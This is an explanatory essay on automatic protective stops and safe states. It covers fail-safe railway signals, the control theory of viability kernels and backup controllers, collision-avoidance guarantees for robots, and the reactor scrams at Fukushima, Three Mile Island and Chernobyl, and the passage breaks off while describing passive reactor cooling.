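# Emergency stops and safe states: when automatic protection can work by stopping, and what happens when it cannot

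## Why is stopping thought to make automatic protection safe?

A protective reflex is an automatic mechanism that detects a dangerous condition and carries out a fixed response without waiting for a person. Railways, factories, power stations and cars use such mechanisms, and most of them work by stopping something. The usual justification is that a stopped system is safe, so a mechanism that acts too readily does little harm. That reasoning suits a train better than an airliner, and it is also doubtful for a patient in the middle of an operation or an AI agent (a program that carries out a series of actions on someone's behalf) halfway through its task.

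An automatic protection system has a trigger, a response and an end state, and the case for letting it act alone depends mainly on the end state. In a nuclear reactor, a reading outside set limits makes the protection system insert the control rods, which ends the chain reaction (a "scram"). On a stock exchange, a price fall of a set size triggers a trading halt, and nobody can trade there until the exchange reopens the market. In a car with automatic emergency braking, sensors detect an imminent collision, a computer applies the brakes, and the car slows or stops.

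### Safe states and ways to fail

A safe state is a condition in which a system can remain, without unacceptable harm, until people take over. The word "unacceptable" is needed because no condition is free of risk. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) likewise defines a safe state as one in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". A car driving normally can meet that definition, so a safe state need not be a stopped one. A resting state is a safe state in which the system does nothing, as when a car is parked.

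A spacecraft can be safe without being at rest. After detecting an error, most spacecraft enter what Siewiorek and Narasimhan's *Fault-Tolerant Architectures for Space and Avionics Applications* calls a "safe" or "hold" mode. The spacecraft sheds nonessential electrical loads, turns its solar panels to collect as much power as possible, avoids irreversible actions such as firing rockets, and waits for commands. Ground staff may need days or weeks to work out what those commands should be, and the spacecraft has to manage its own power and temperature during that time.

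A system is fail-safe if a failure puts it into a safe state, usually by stopping it. The standard example is a railway signal controlled by a track circuit, which William Robinson first applied to a railway in 1872. A battery at one end of a stretch of track sends current through the rails to a relay, an electrically operated switch, at the other end. While the current flows, the relay holds its upper contacts closed and the signal shows green. When a train arrives, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and short the battery, so the upper contacts open and the signal turns red.

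A broken wire or a loss of power produces a red or dark signal, and a train driver must stop at either. *Automatic Train Control Technology*, an appendix to a 1976 study by the US Office of Technology Assessment, describes how the relays were designed to ensure this. Gravity rather than a spring returns the relay to its dropped position, and at least one contact in each pair contains carbon so that the two cannot weld together. The signal turns green only when the circuit supplies positive evidence that the track is clear. This design also causes delays. According to Network Rail's *Track circuits explained* (2019), a blown fuse or a stolen cable normally has the same effect as a train on the line, and staff then signal trains by hand at reduced speed.

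Track circuits can also fail the other way. The trade magazine Rail Engineer reports that corrosion and contamination on the rails can make trains "disappear" from the circuit. Railway engineers call this a wrong-side failure, as opposed to a right-side failure, which ends in a safe condition. "Fail-safe" therefore describes a system together with a particular fault. Stolte and colleagues make this exact by giving each combination of faults *f* a value *o(f)*:

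- *o(f)* = 1 if the system is in a safe state and still does its job;
- *o(f)* = 0 if it is in a safe state and no longer does its job;
- *o(f)* = −1 otherwise.

On this scale, a system is fail-safe for the faults that score 0. A track circuit scores 0 for a cut cable and −1 for a film of dirt that keeps it from detecting a train. To call a whole system fail-safe, an engineer would have to know every possible combination of faults, which the same paper calls "challenging to say the least".

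An aircraft's flight-control system has no equivalent of the red signal, because the aircraft needs control for as long as it is in the air. It has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a failure because stopping would be dangerous. In the notation above, it scores 1, with no loss of normal performance. However, some of the publications that Stolte and colleagues surveyed use "fail-operational" for a system that keeps only its core functions going until it reaches a defined state.

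A fail-passive system falls between the two. It stops working without disturbing the thing it controls, so that a person can take over. When an aircraft lands automatically in fog, the type of system required depends on the decision height, the height by which pilots must abandon the landing unless they can see enough to continue. EASA, the European aviation regulator, accepts a fail-passive system for decision heights of 15 metres or more in its *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for All-weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022), since the pilot should then see well enough to land by hand if the system stops working. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022), part of the same rules, requires the system to detect and neutralise all but extremely remote failures before they significantly affect the aircraft's trim, flight path or attitude. For decision heights below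 15 metres, EASA requires a fail-operational system. It also sets an "alert height" of at least 30 metres, below which the crew ignores the failure of one redundant unit and continues the approach, because continuing is safer than reacting so close to the ground.

The signal and the autopilot differ in what they control, not in the quality of their electronics. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of software that recognises a machine's surroundings. If this software fails in a robot vacuum cleaner, switching it off is enough to reach a safe state, but a moving driverless vehicle with the same fault may need to slow down gradually and signal a warning to others. Driver assistance falls in between, because switching it off works only while there is a driver to warn. *The safe state*, a paper from the car software supplier Elektrobit, explains that most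 driver assistance functions respond to an error by switching off and warning the driver.

### The argument and its conditions

Set out in steps, the argument for automatic stopping runs as follows.

1. Some dangers develop faster than a person can recognise them and act.
2. If the alarm is true, the fixed response puts the system into a safe state.
3. If the alarm is false, the response puts the system into the same safe state, and the only loss is an interruption.
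4. Nobody therefore needs to establish whether the alarm is true before the mechanism acts.

A little arithmetic shows how much work the cheap false alarm does. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is true, *H* the harm that a stop would then avert, and *C* the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is better on average when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If an accident would do 10,000 times as much harm as a needless stop, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of real danger exceeds about one in 10,000. A crude sensor can meet that standard. If a needless stop does as much harm as the accident, the chance of danger must exceed one half, so the mechanism has to be right more often than not when it stops.

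Airbags don't fit this argument well, because they act without human approval even though a false alarm is dangerous. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the guidelines to the car industry's safety standard ISO 26262, lists unintended deployment as a hazard. Its example design uses two independent accelerometers, pointing in different directions, and two independent firing circuits that must both close before the airbag inflates. Engineers can thus justify an automatic response by making false alarms very rare instead of making their consequences minor. But this requires better evidence from the sensors, and stopping was attractive as a response because it seemed justifiable even on poor evidence.

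For both true and false alarms to end well, five conditions have to hold.

1. A safe state exists. A train has one on most stretches of line, whereas a cruising airliner has none until it lands.
2. The designers know the safe state in advance. A fixed response cannot search for a good outcome in the moment of danger, so somebody must have chosen one beforehand.
3. The system can reach the safe state in time. Railway engineers provide for this by dividing the line into blocks and commanding speeds at which a train can brake before the end of a block that it must not leave.
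4. The state stays safe without further action. A parked car meets this condition. A spacecraft in its "safe" mode does not, since it depends on working power and temperature control.
5. The state is safe for bystanders too. Stolte and colleagues point out that other road users may have to adapt to an automated vehicle that pulls over after a fault, so nobody can judge the vehicle's safe state by looking at the vehicle alone.

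How strict the last condition is depends on what counts as harm. ISO 26262 defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, which excludes damage to property or reputation. A stop that costs people only money would therefore meet the condition. This definition is reasonable for brakes but of little use for a stock exchange.

An officially named end state may not meet the conditions. An automated vehicle that cannot finish its trip must reach a "minimal risk condition", which means it is stable and stopped. Stolte and colleagues observe that the risk in that condition may still exceed the accepted threshold, in which case it is not a safe state. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) applies their distinction between a minimal risk condition and a safe state to remotely driven vehicles.

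### Three ways to stop a machine

The argument also treats stopping as a single action, whereas IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories.

| Stop category | How the machine stops | Power to the motors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | Off |
| 1 | The controller brings the machine to rest, then cuts the power | Off |
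| 2 | The controller brings the machine to rest | On |

A category 0 stop needs the fewest working parts, but the controller cannot influence how the machine comes to rest. Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, calls it an uncontrolled stop. A heavy arm may keep coasting, and a raised load may fall unless a separate brake holds it. In a category 1 stop, the controller can slow the arm in an orderly way, but only if the controller and motors still work, and one of them may be the part that failed. A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered. According to Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, the robot also stays on its planned path while it slows down. A powered machine can hold a load in place and resume quickly, but it can also start moving again if another fault occurs.

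For emergencies, manufacturers prefer stops that end with the power off. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* allows a sensor that detects a person's presence to trigger a protective stop of category 0 or 1, which both end with the power off. According to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor maker wenglor, category 2 is for changing operating modes, not for shutting down in an emergency. This preference makes sense if the machine is harmless without power. But if someone's safety depends on motors holding up a load, cutting the power creates the danger, and the designer has to add a brake or choose another end state.

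### The time available

Even a good end state is useless if the system arrives too late. Car engineers measure the time available as the fault tolerant time interval, which *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) defines as the time from the occurrence of a fault to the violation of a safety goal. ISO 26262 requires engineers to identify this interval and divide it up, although the same paper finds very little guidance on how to do so. Arteris' *The Top 35 ISO 26262 acronyms and abbreviations*, a chip-technology company's glossary, divides it into detection, reaction and the move to the safe state. If reaction time includes that last step, the rule is

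$$t_{\text{detection}} + t_{\text{reaction}} < T_{\text{hazard}}$$

where *T*<sub>hazard</sub> is the time in which the fault becomes a hazard. Its length differs enormously between systems. Siewiorek and Narasimhan put the time for responding to an outage at milliseconds for aircraft, hours for commercial computers and days for a spacecraft cruising between planets.

In an invented example, a tank normally holds gas at 8 bar and becomes dangerous at 10. An inlet valve sticks open and the pressure rises by half a bar per second, which leaves 4 seconds. A sensor set to 8.5 bar detects the fault after 1 second, and a shut-off valve takes another 2 seconds to close. The total is 3 seconds, less than the 4 available, and the pressure peaks at 9.5 bar. An operator who needs 10 seconds to read the gauge and reach the valve would be far too late.

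Now suppose the plant's managers, tired of false alarms, raise the sensor's setting to 9.25 bar. Detection then takes 2.5 seconds and the total becomes 4.5 seconds, so the tank reaches 10 bar half a second before the valve has closed. The lower setting closes the valve 1.5 seconds sooner but causes more false alarms, which the plant can tolerate only as long as closing the valve unnecessarily does no harm.

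## What does a guarantee of safety require mathematically?

A gas tank is safe once its inlet valve closes, because nothing then raises the pressure. A moving machine is harder to make safe, since a car or an aircraft can obey every safety rule at one moment and have no way of obeying them a few seconds later. Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, sets out what a designer must prove to rule this out.

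*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) is a tutorial on run time assurance, a way of keeping a machine safe while it operates, even if nobody has verified its main controller. That controller may be a person, an autopilot or a neural network. A monitor passes on the main controller's commands as long as they are safe, and otherwise changes or replaces them. For example, Auto GCAS pulls F-16 fighters out of dives towards the ground. The guarantee depends on the monitor and its fallback, so it holds however complicated or unreliable the main controller is.

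### Allowed states and safe states

The state *x* of a machine is the list of numbers that determine how it can move next, such as its position and speed. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment. If a function *φ<sub>i</sub>* is zero or positive exactly when rule *i* holds, the constraint set is

$$C_A = \{x : \varphi_i(x) \ge 0 \text{ for every rule } i\}$$

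Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft flying in formation that must stay at least 30 metres from its leader. A state with 31 metres between them belongs to the constraint set, even if the following aircraft is closing in too fast to turn, climb or descend in time.

A safe set leaves such states out. It is a part of the constraint set that the machine, under a given controller, never leaves once it is inside:

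$$x(t_0) \in C_S \;\Rightarrow\; x(t) \in C_S \text{ for all } t \ge t_0, \quad \text{where } C_S \subseteq C_A$$

Mathematicians call such a set forward invariant. Whether a set has this property depends on the controller as well as the machine, so the same car can have a large safe set with one controller and a small one with another.

A set *S* is control invariant if at least one controller can keep the machine inside it, using only the braking, steering and power that the machine really has. If *U* stands for those available inputs, the condition is

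$$\text{there is a controller } u: S \to U \text{ such that } x(t_0) \in S \;\Rightarrow\; x(t) \in S \text{ for all } t \ge t_0$$

The viability kernel is the largest control invariant part of the constraint set. It contains all the states from which some sequence of actions can still avoid failure for ever. Let *x<sup>u</sup>*(*t*) be the state that the machine reaches after time *t* if it starts at *x* and follows controller *u*. Then

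$$V = \{x : \text{there is a } u \text{ such that } x^u(t) \in C_A \text{ for all } t \ge 0\}$$

No controller can prevent a machine outside the kernel from failing. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Value Functions* that a machine that leaves the kernel will fail within a finite time, even if it has not failed yet.

All these definitions are relative to the written rules, so a rule about the distance between two aircraft does not protect people on the ground.

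### A car and a wall

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the kernel with a car driving straight towards a wall. Let *d* be its distance from the wall in metres and *v* its speed towards the wall in metres per second, and suppose that it can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared. The only rule is that *d* must not fall below zero. Braking from speed *v* takes *v* seconds and covers *v*²/2 metres, so a car that is moving towards the wall is in the viability kernel only if

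$$\frac{v^2}{2} \le d, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad v \le \sqrt{2d}$$

At a distance of 8 metres, the highest safe speed is √16, or 4 metres per second. A car at that speed stops just as it reaches the wall. At 5 metres per second it would need 12.5 metres to stop, so even with full braking it reaches the wall after 2 seconds, still moving at 3 metres per second. The crash is already inevitable during those 2 seconds, even though the car has not yet hit anything or broken any rule.

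Braking is still worthwhile in that situation because it cuts the impact speed from 5 to 3 metres per second and the impact energy by 64 per cent. A protective reflex can therefore reduce harm outside the kernel, but it can no longer guarantee that harm is prevented.

The zone from which a crash is inevitable grows quickly with speed. In this example, it extends half a metre from the wall when the car is moving at 1 metre per second and 50 metres at 10 metres per second. *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of LaValle's textbook on planning, also points out this rapid growth.

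The result also depends on an accurate figure for the brakes. If a wet road reduces the maximum deceleration to 0.8 metres per second squared, the highest safe speed at 8 metres falls to about 3.6 metres per second. A car travelling at the old limit of 4 metres per second would then hit the wall at about 1.8 metres per second. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid if the real machine deviates significantly from it. One remedy is to prove that a set stays invariant under every disturbance within stated bounds, as *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances* (Abate and Coogan, 2020) requires. This makes the safe set smaller and still gives no protection against disturbances beyond those bounds.

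### When a short look-ahead is enough

The car's kernel has a one-line formula, but for most machines nobody can write one down. The standard way to compute the kernel numerically is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which works backwards from the failure states on a grid. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a grid for two variables has 10,000 points, and a grid for ten has 10<sup>20</sup>.

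Engineers can avoid this computation by starting from a single manoeuvre. A backup controller is a simple, trusted controller that takes over and steers the machine to safety, for instance by braking fully and then holding the car still. If *x<sup>b</sup>*(*t*) is the state that the machine reaches from *x* after *t* seconds under the backup controller, the states from which this manoeuvre works are

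$$C_S = \{x : x^b(t) \in C_A \text{ for all } t \ge 0\}$$

A computer can check a state by simulating the manoeuvre from there, but it cannot simulate an infinite future, and cutting the simulation short can give wrong answers. For example, a 1-second simulation would pass the car that starts 8 metres from the wall at 5 metres per second, because after 1 second of full braking it is still 3.5 metres away. The car would hit the wall a second later.

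The simulation has to end in a backup set, which is a set of states, known in advance, in which the backup controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. For the car, this is the set of all stationary states in front of the wall. With a look-ahead of *T* seconds and a backup set *C<sub>b</sub>*, the test becomes

$$C_S = \{x : x^b(t) \in C_A \text{ for } 0 \le t \le T, \text{ and } x^b(T) \in C_b\}$$

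The car at 5 metres per second now fails, because it is still moving when the simulation ends. A state that passes is safe for ever, because the simulation covers the first *T* seconds and the proof that the machine can stay in the backup set covers all the time after that. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) restates this as a theorem: if the backup controller never lets the machine leave the backup set *C<sub>b</sub>*, the set of states that pass the test is control invariant for every *T* above zero.

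The main controller can still do most of the driving. In model predictive shielding, the monitor simulates one step of the main controller followed by the backup manoeuvre. If this combined path passes the test, the step goes ahead; otherwise, the backup controller carries out the manoeuvre that passed one step earlier. The machine therefore keeps a working backup manoeuvre until it has another. Some of these interventions are unnecessary. Kim and colleagues note that these monitors test whether the backup manoeuvre would still work after an action, so they may override a main controller that would have stayed safe by itself.

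The main controller's freedom depends on *T*. Braking from 3 metres per second takes 3 seconds, so a 3-second look-ahead forbids higher speeds even if the wall is a kilometre away. With no look-ahead, the car could never start moving. A longer look-ahead gives the controller more freedom, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that long predictions are more sensitive to noise. A larger backup set would shorten the simulation but require more computation beforehand. The simulation checks only a finite number of moments, so designers need small time steps or a safety margin to rule out a violation between them.

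Without a known backup set, the most that can be guaranteed is that the machine can avoid breaking a rule for the next *T* seconds. For the car at 5 metres per second, a 1-second guarantee is true but useless. A time-limited guarantee is useful if something else will make the machine safe within that time, such as a driver taking the wheel or an obstacle moving away. Repeating the test does not make the guarantee permanent, because the same car passes the 1-second test at first and fails it 1.5 seconds later, when no action can prevent the crash.

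### The end state need not be rest

A machine can stay inside a backup set while it keeps moving, although the argument for automatic stopping assumes that it ends up at rest. The backup sets that Hobbs and colleagues list include parked ground vehicles, circles in which a fixed-wing aircraft can loiter, and safe orbits for spacecraft.

One of their calculations shows how this works for a vehicle that cannot stop. The vehicle moves at a constant speed of 1 and can turn by at most 1 radian per second, so its tightest circle has a radius of 1. It must not cross a straight boundary. The backup controller is a steady turn in one direction, say to the left, and a state is safe under this controller if the whole circle lies on the permitted side. The distance that the vehicle needs depends on its heading:

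- If it is heading straight for the boundary, it needs a distance of 1.
- If it is moving parallel to the boundary and the boundary is on its left, it needs a distance of 2, because the turn first takes it closer.
- If it is moving parallel to the boundary and the boundary is on its right, it needs no distance at all.

A vehicle with the boundary 1 unit to its left would therefore fail the test, even though it could stay safe by turning right. Checking a single fixed manoeuvre is easy, but it identifies only some of the states in the viability kernel.

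In the spacecraft example, one spacecraft must stay a minimum distance from another without running out of fuel. It can keep a fixed position ahead of or behind the other on the same orbit, or follow an ellipse around it. Neither requires thrust in the model, so the spacecraft uses no fuel and can stay there indefinitely.

A loitering aircraft cannot circle forever, because it burns fuel. If its designers add fuel to the state and require that the tank never run dry, the loiter circle is no longer a backup set. It guarantees safety only while the fuel lasts, so a permanent guarantee has to include a landing. Loitering can still be a safe state in practice if people can take over before the fuel runs out.

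Many of these sets are also very thin. Hobbs and colleagues observe that a set of resting states or orbits may have no volume, so the slightest push moves the machine out of it. Designers then need either a controller that brings the machine back or a larger invariant region around the set.

### Nonexistent, unknown or out of reach

Engineers who say that a machine has no safe state may mean different things, and the remedies differ too.

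- **No safe state exists.** The viability kernel is empty, so failure follows from every starting point. An aircraft with limited fuel and nowhere to land is in this position. Only a change to the machine, its surroundings or the rules can help.
- **Nobody knows a safe state.** The kernel is not empty, but the designers have not found a backup set in it. More analysis may solve the problem without any change to the machine.
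- **The machine cannot reach a safe state from where it is.** A backup set exists, but the current state lies outside the kernel. This is the position of the car at 5 metres per second. The monitor should have acted earlier, and all it can do now is limit the damage.

A failed test does not show which of these is true. The turning vehicle failed only because its backup controller always turned left. Many states that fail can pass with a better manoeuvre or a longer look-ahead.

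### Obstacles that move

Robotics researchers have their own term for states outside the kernel. Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, define an inevitable collision state as one from which the robot eventually hits an obstacle, no matter what it does. If Φ is the set of all control sequences that the robot can carry out, a state *s* is an inevitable collision state when

$$\text{for every } \phi \in \Phi \text{ there is a time } t \text{ at which } \phi(s,t) \text{ is a collision}$$

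The definition covers moving obstacles as well as fixed ones, and with moving obstacles a robot may be unable to save itself by stopping. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, considers a robot with speed *v* and maximum deceleration *a* that meets an object coming towards it at speed *v<sub>b</sub>*. To avoid a collision on a straight path, it needs a distance of

$$\frac{(v+v_b)^2}{2a}$$

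In the car example, a car at 4 metres per second needs 8 metres to stop in front of a wall. If an object is approaching at 2 metres per second, the car needs 18 metres, and stopping is not enough because the object would hit it while it stood still. The car must reverse until it is moving away at 2 metres per second and then keep that speed, so it can be safe without being at rest.

Fraichard concludes that, to guarantee safety, a robot has to consider its own dynamics, the future movements of other objects and an unlimited span of time. The last requirement has exceptions. If nothing else moves, looking ahead as far as the robot's stopping time is enough, and so is looking ahead to its arrival at a destination known to be safe.

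None of the working robots in Fraichard's review met all these requirements. The museum guides Rhino, Minerva and Robox, for example, chose speeds at which they could stop before hitting anything, but their software treated walking visitors as stationary. They still operated in crowds without noticeable collision problems. Fraichard conjectures that this was only because visitors avoided the robots, and that collisions could have happened among blind people. The paper does not test this idea, but it is a reason to be cautious about good safety records, since bystanders may have prevented some of the collisions.

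To stay out of inevitable collision states, a robot has to know what everything around it will do. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff and colleagues point out that this makes it impossible to tell, in a crowd, whether a state is an inevitable collision state. If a cautious designer assumes that each person may go anywhere within reach, someone who walks at up to 2 metres per second could be anywhere within 10 metres after 5 seconds, an area of about 314 square metres. Fraichard explains in a later article that these areas grow until they cover every position, which leaves the robot without any safe plan. Althoff and colleagues instead calculate the probability of a collision, which lets the robot move through the crowd but no longer guarantees safety.

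Fraichard's alternative is to "guarantee less" rather than nothing. This weaker guarantee, called passive motion safety, is that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) defines a braking inevitable collision state as one from which the robot will hit something before it stops, however it brakes. The paper proves that its navigation method, PassAvoid, always keeps the robot out of such states, even if the robot sees only part of its surroundings and cannot predict what other objects will do.

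The proof is possible because the rule is weaker. A collision now counts as a failure only if the robot is moving, so every stationary state is safe by definition. A robot can therefore satisfy the rule and still endanger bystanders, for example by driving into a cyclist's path and stopping just before the cyclist hits it, or by stopping in a doorway and blocking people's way out of a burning building. Fraichard notes that no collisions would happen if every moving object followed the same rule, but a cyclist with too little room to brake cannot follow it, and neither can someone who does not see the robot.

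*Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* describes an algorithm that approximates the viability kernel and achieves permanent safety in two special cases with moving obstacles, although according to the paper this is impossible in general.

### Backup sets for learned controllers

Many new controllers are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Schoellig and colleagues list no built-in safety guarantee for reinforcement learning that doesn't use a model of the machine. An external monitor with a backup set can add a guarantee, but someone has to find the backup set first.

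Much recent work assumes this step is already done. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) presents a monitor that can protect any neural network, but it assumes "privileged access" to a backup controller and a matching invariant set. The three methods that Kim and colleagues compare also start from a known backup controller and backup set. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) identifies the same limitation in earlier shielding methods, which need a description of the safe states before they can plan a way back to them.

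*Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (Chun, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that computes a larger backup set from a small one. The algorithm works backwards from the small set to find states from which a controller can bring the machine into it without breaking a rule or exceeding the machine's physical limits. Under some further conditions, these states form a valid backup set themselves. The proof uses polynomials written as sums of squares, which can never be negative, so it doesn't need a grid. But the method requires the machine's equations of motion to be polynomials or have good polynomial approximations.

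Another approach is to train the backup controller. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) begin with a small region around an equilibrium, a condition the machine can maintain, and prove that a simple controller can keep the machine in that region. They then train a neural network to bring the machine there from as many other states as possible. The network itself needs no proof, because a state counts as safe only if a simulation of the network's manoeuvre from that state ends in the proven region. If the network is poorly trained, fewer states count as safe, but those that do are still safe.

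Yun and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In one, a vehicle had to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane. Its proven region surrounded the state of driving straight along the centre at 5 metres per second, so here too the vehicle was still moving in the end state. With a longer look-ahead, the learned safe set covered 98.18 per cent of the largest possible safe set on the cross-section the researchers examined.

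In the other simulation, a drone with ten state variables had to follow a vertical loop without rising above 3 metres, although the loop went higher. The learned backup controller could recover from 84 per cent of the relevant states, compared with 60 per cent for a hand-designed one. Near the height limit, the figures were 69.3 and 35.5 per cent. The full system broke no safety rule in 10,000 test runs on each task. When the researchers removed the safety layer from the trained drone controller, none of its runs was safe, so the main controller had come to depend on the layer completely.

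These guarantees assume that the designers know the equations of motion exactly and that no random disturbances occur. Like the method of Chun and colleagues, this one also enlarges an existing backup set and does not find the first one. For a car or a drone, engineers can usually find a starting point by looking for an equilibrium in the equations of motion. They cannot do this for a system that nobody can describe with such equations.

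## Do reactor scrams and trading halts end in a safe state?

Nuclear reactors and stock exchanges are the usual examples of systems that can protect themselves by stopping, but neither comes fully to rest. A shut-down reactor keeps producing heat, and investors still own shares and owe money while they cannot trade. Physicists have good equations for what a reactor does after it stops, but nobody has equally good ones for a market, where investors know that trading may stop and act on that knowledge in advance.

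### Why a shut-down reactor stays hot

A power reactor runs on a chain reaction. A neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, which splits into two smaller nuclei (fission products) and releases heat and two or three more neutrons. At steady power, an average of one neutron from each fission causes another fission. In a scram, control rods made of boron or another strong neutron absorber enter the core. Each generation of neutrons then causes fewer fissions than the one before, and the chain reaction dies out within seconds. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the rods above the core, so a power cut also makes them drop.

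The rods have no effect on the fission products already in the fuel. Many of these are radioactive and give off heat as they decay, whatever surrounds them. Touran (2011), a nuclear engineer, puts this decay heat at 6 to 7 per cent of full power immediately after a shutdown. A standard approximation, which Homo Deus Lab's *Decay Heat Simulator* uses, is

$$\frac{P(t)}{P_0} = 0.066\left[t^{-0.2} - (t+T)^{-0.2}\right]$$

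Here *P*(*t*) is the decay heat *t* seconds after shutdown, *P*<sub>0</sub> is the power before shutdown, and *T* is how many seconds the reactor had been running. Engineers often credit the formula to the physicists Way and Wigner, but Argonne National Laboratory notes that the papers cited for it do not appear to contain it.

For a reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 megawatts that has run for 500 days (43.2 million seconds), the first term in the brackets is 0.441 one minute after shutdown and the second is 0.030. Their difference, multiplied by 0.066, is 2.7 per cent of full power.

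| Time after the scram | Share of full power | Decay heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.7% | 81 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 33 MW |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 14.5 MW |
| 1 week | 0.3% | 8 MW |

These figures are rough. The simulator displays 45 megawatts after an hour, more than its formula gives. But even 33 megawatts can boil away about 14 kilograms of water every second, or some 50 tonnes an hour. The heat also falls more and more slowly, so waiting does not solve the problem quickly. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, which reproduces a US Department of Energy handbook, explains that without adequate cooling the core heats up until the fuel melts.

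A scram ends the chain reaction but does not by itself produce a safe state. *Understanding the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, by TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, describes the goal as "cold shutdown", in which the water in the reactor is below 100°C. To get there, operators have to inject coolant, lower the pressure and remove the decay heat.

### Three accidents

An automatic scram shut down the three reactors running at Fukushima when an earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan on 11 March 2011. The earthquake also damaged the power lines to the site, according to NucNet's *IAEA Fukushima Report* (2015), a summary of the International Atomic Energy Agency's findings. Emergency diesel generators supplied power until a tsunami arrived about 50 minutes after the earthquake and flooded most of them, along with much of the electrical equipment.

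Unit 1 lost its cooling almost at once. Pumps driven by the reactors' steam cooled unit 3 for about a day and a half and unit 2 for nearly three days before stopping. By then the decay heat was only about 0.4 per cent of full power, but all three cores melted. TEPCO attributes the accident to the failure to cool the reactors.

An automatic stop can lead to a safe state after a false alarm but not after a true one, although the argument for automatic stopping depends on both being safe. At Fukushima, a false alarm would have left the shut-down reactors with grid power and working pumps. The real earthquake triggered the scram but also cut the power lines, and the tsunami it caused destroyed the backup supply. Designers therefore have to assess whether a stopped state is safe under the conditions that make a stop necessary.

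The scram also worked at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. According to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the US nuclear industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, a pump that supplied cooling water stopped, the reactor shut down automatically, and the pressure rose until a relief valve opened. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open.

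A light in the control room showed that the power holding the valve open was off, and the operators took this to mean the valve had shut. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons (120,000 litres) of coolant escaped, more than a third of the total.

Meanwhile the plant's high-pressure injection system had started automatically and was replacing the lost water. The operators cut its flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 because they feared that the plant's whole cooling system was filling with water, according to the *Report Of The President's Commission* on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979). Their training had conditioned them to keep the water in one tank, the pressuriser, at a specified level. The commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged if they had left the injection alone, even with the valve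 stuck open.

The most important automatic response at Three Mile Island was to keep a pump running. A safe state only has to last until people take over, but this helps little if they misunderstand the plant's condition.

At Chernobyl, on 26 April 1986, the scram itself contributed to the accident. The operators were running a test at low power, with nearly all the control rods withdrawn. According to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, an operator pressed the trip button at 1:23:40. Three seconds later, power had passed 530 megawatts and alarms signalled that it was rising rapidly. The operating log records severe shocks and states that the rods stopped before they reached the bottom.

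The danger came from the shape of the rods, each of which had a length of graphite hanging below its absorbing part. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with a column of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the chain reaction in the lower part of the core grew stronger before the absorber arrived. Full insertion took about 18 seconds. INSAG-7, the International Atomic Energy Agency's 1992 report on the accident, explains that the size of this "positive scram" effect depended on how power was distributed in the core and how the reactor was operating.

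Nuclear Engineering International reports that experts still debate what started the runaway. One view is that the cooling pumps slowed down and the water at the bottom of the core began to boil, which increases the power in this type of reactor, and that the operator pressed the button too late. The other main view is that the rods set off the runaway. On either view, pressing the button could not make the core safe in the state it was in.

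The same button would have shut the reactor down if enough rods had already been in the core. A fixed response must therefore be proven safe in every state in which somebody might use it, much as a backup controller is tested from the machine's current state. Operators had a warning from tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, which revealed the effect in 1983. After the accident, engineers changed the rods, shortened the insertion time to about 12 seconds and required operators to keep more absorbers in the core.

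### Cooling without pumps

Designers of newer reactors try to make them stay safe after shutdown without electricity or prompt action by operators. This approach, called passive safety, relies on gravity, evaporation and the tendency of hot water to rise.

Westinghouse's AP1000, which runs in China and the United States, can cool its core without pumps if the normal cooling fails. Valves open a path from the reactor to a heat exchanger in a large tank of water, and several of these valves open by themselves when they lose power or compressed air. Hot water rises from the core to the heat exchanger, gives up its heat to the tank and sinks back. When the water in the tank boils, the steam condenses on the inside of the steel vessel around the reactor and runs back down. Air flowing past the outside of the vessel carries the heat away, helped by water that drains onto the vessel from a tank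 on the roof.

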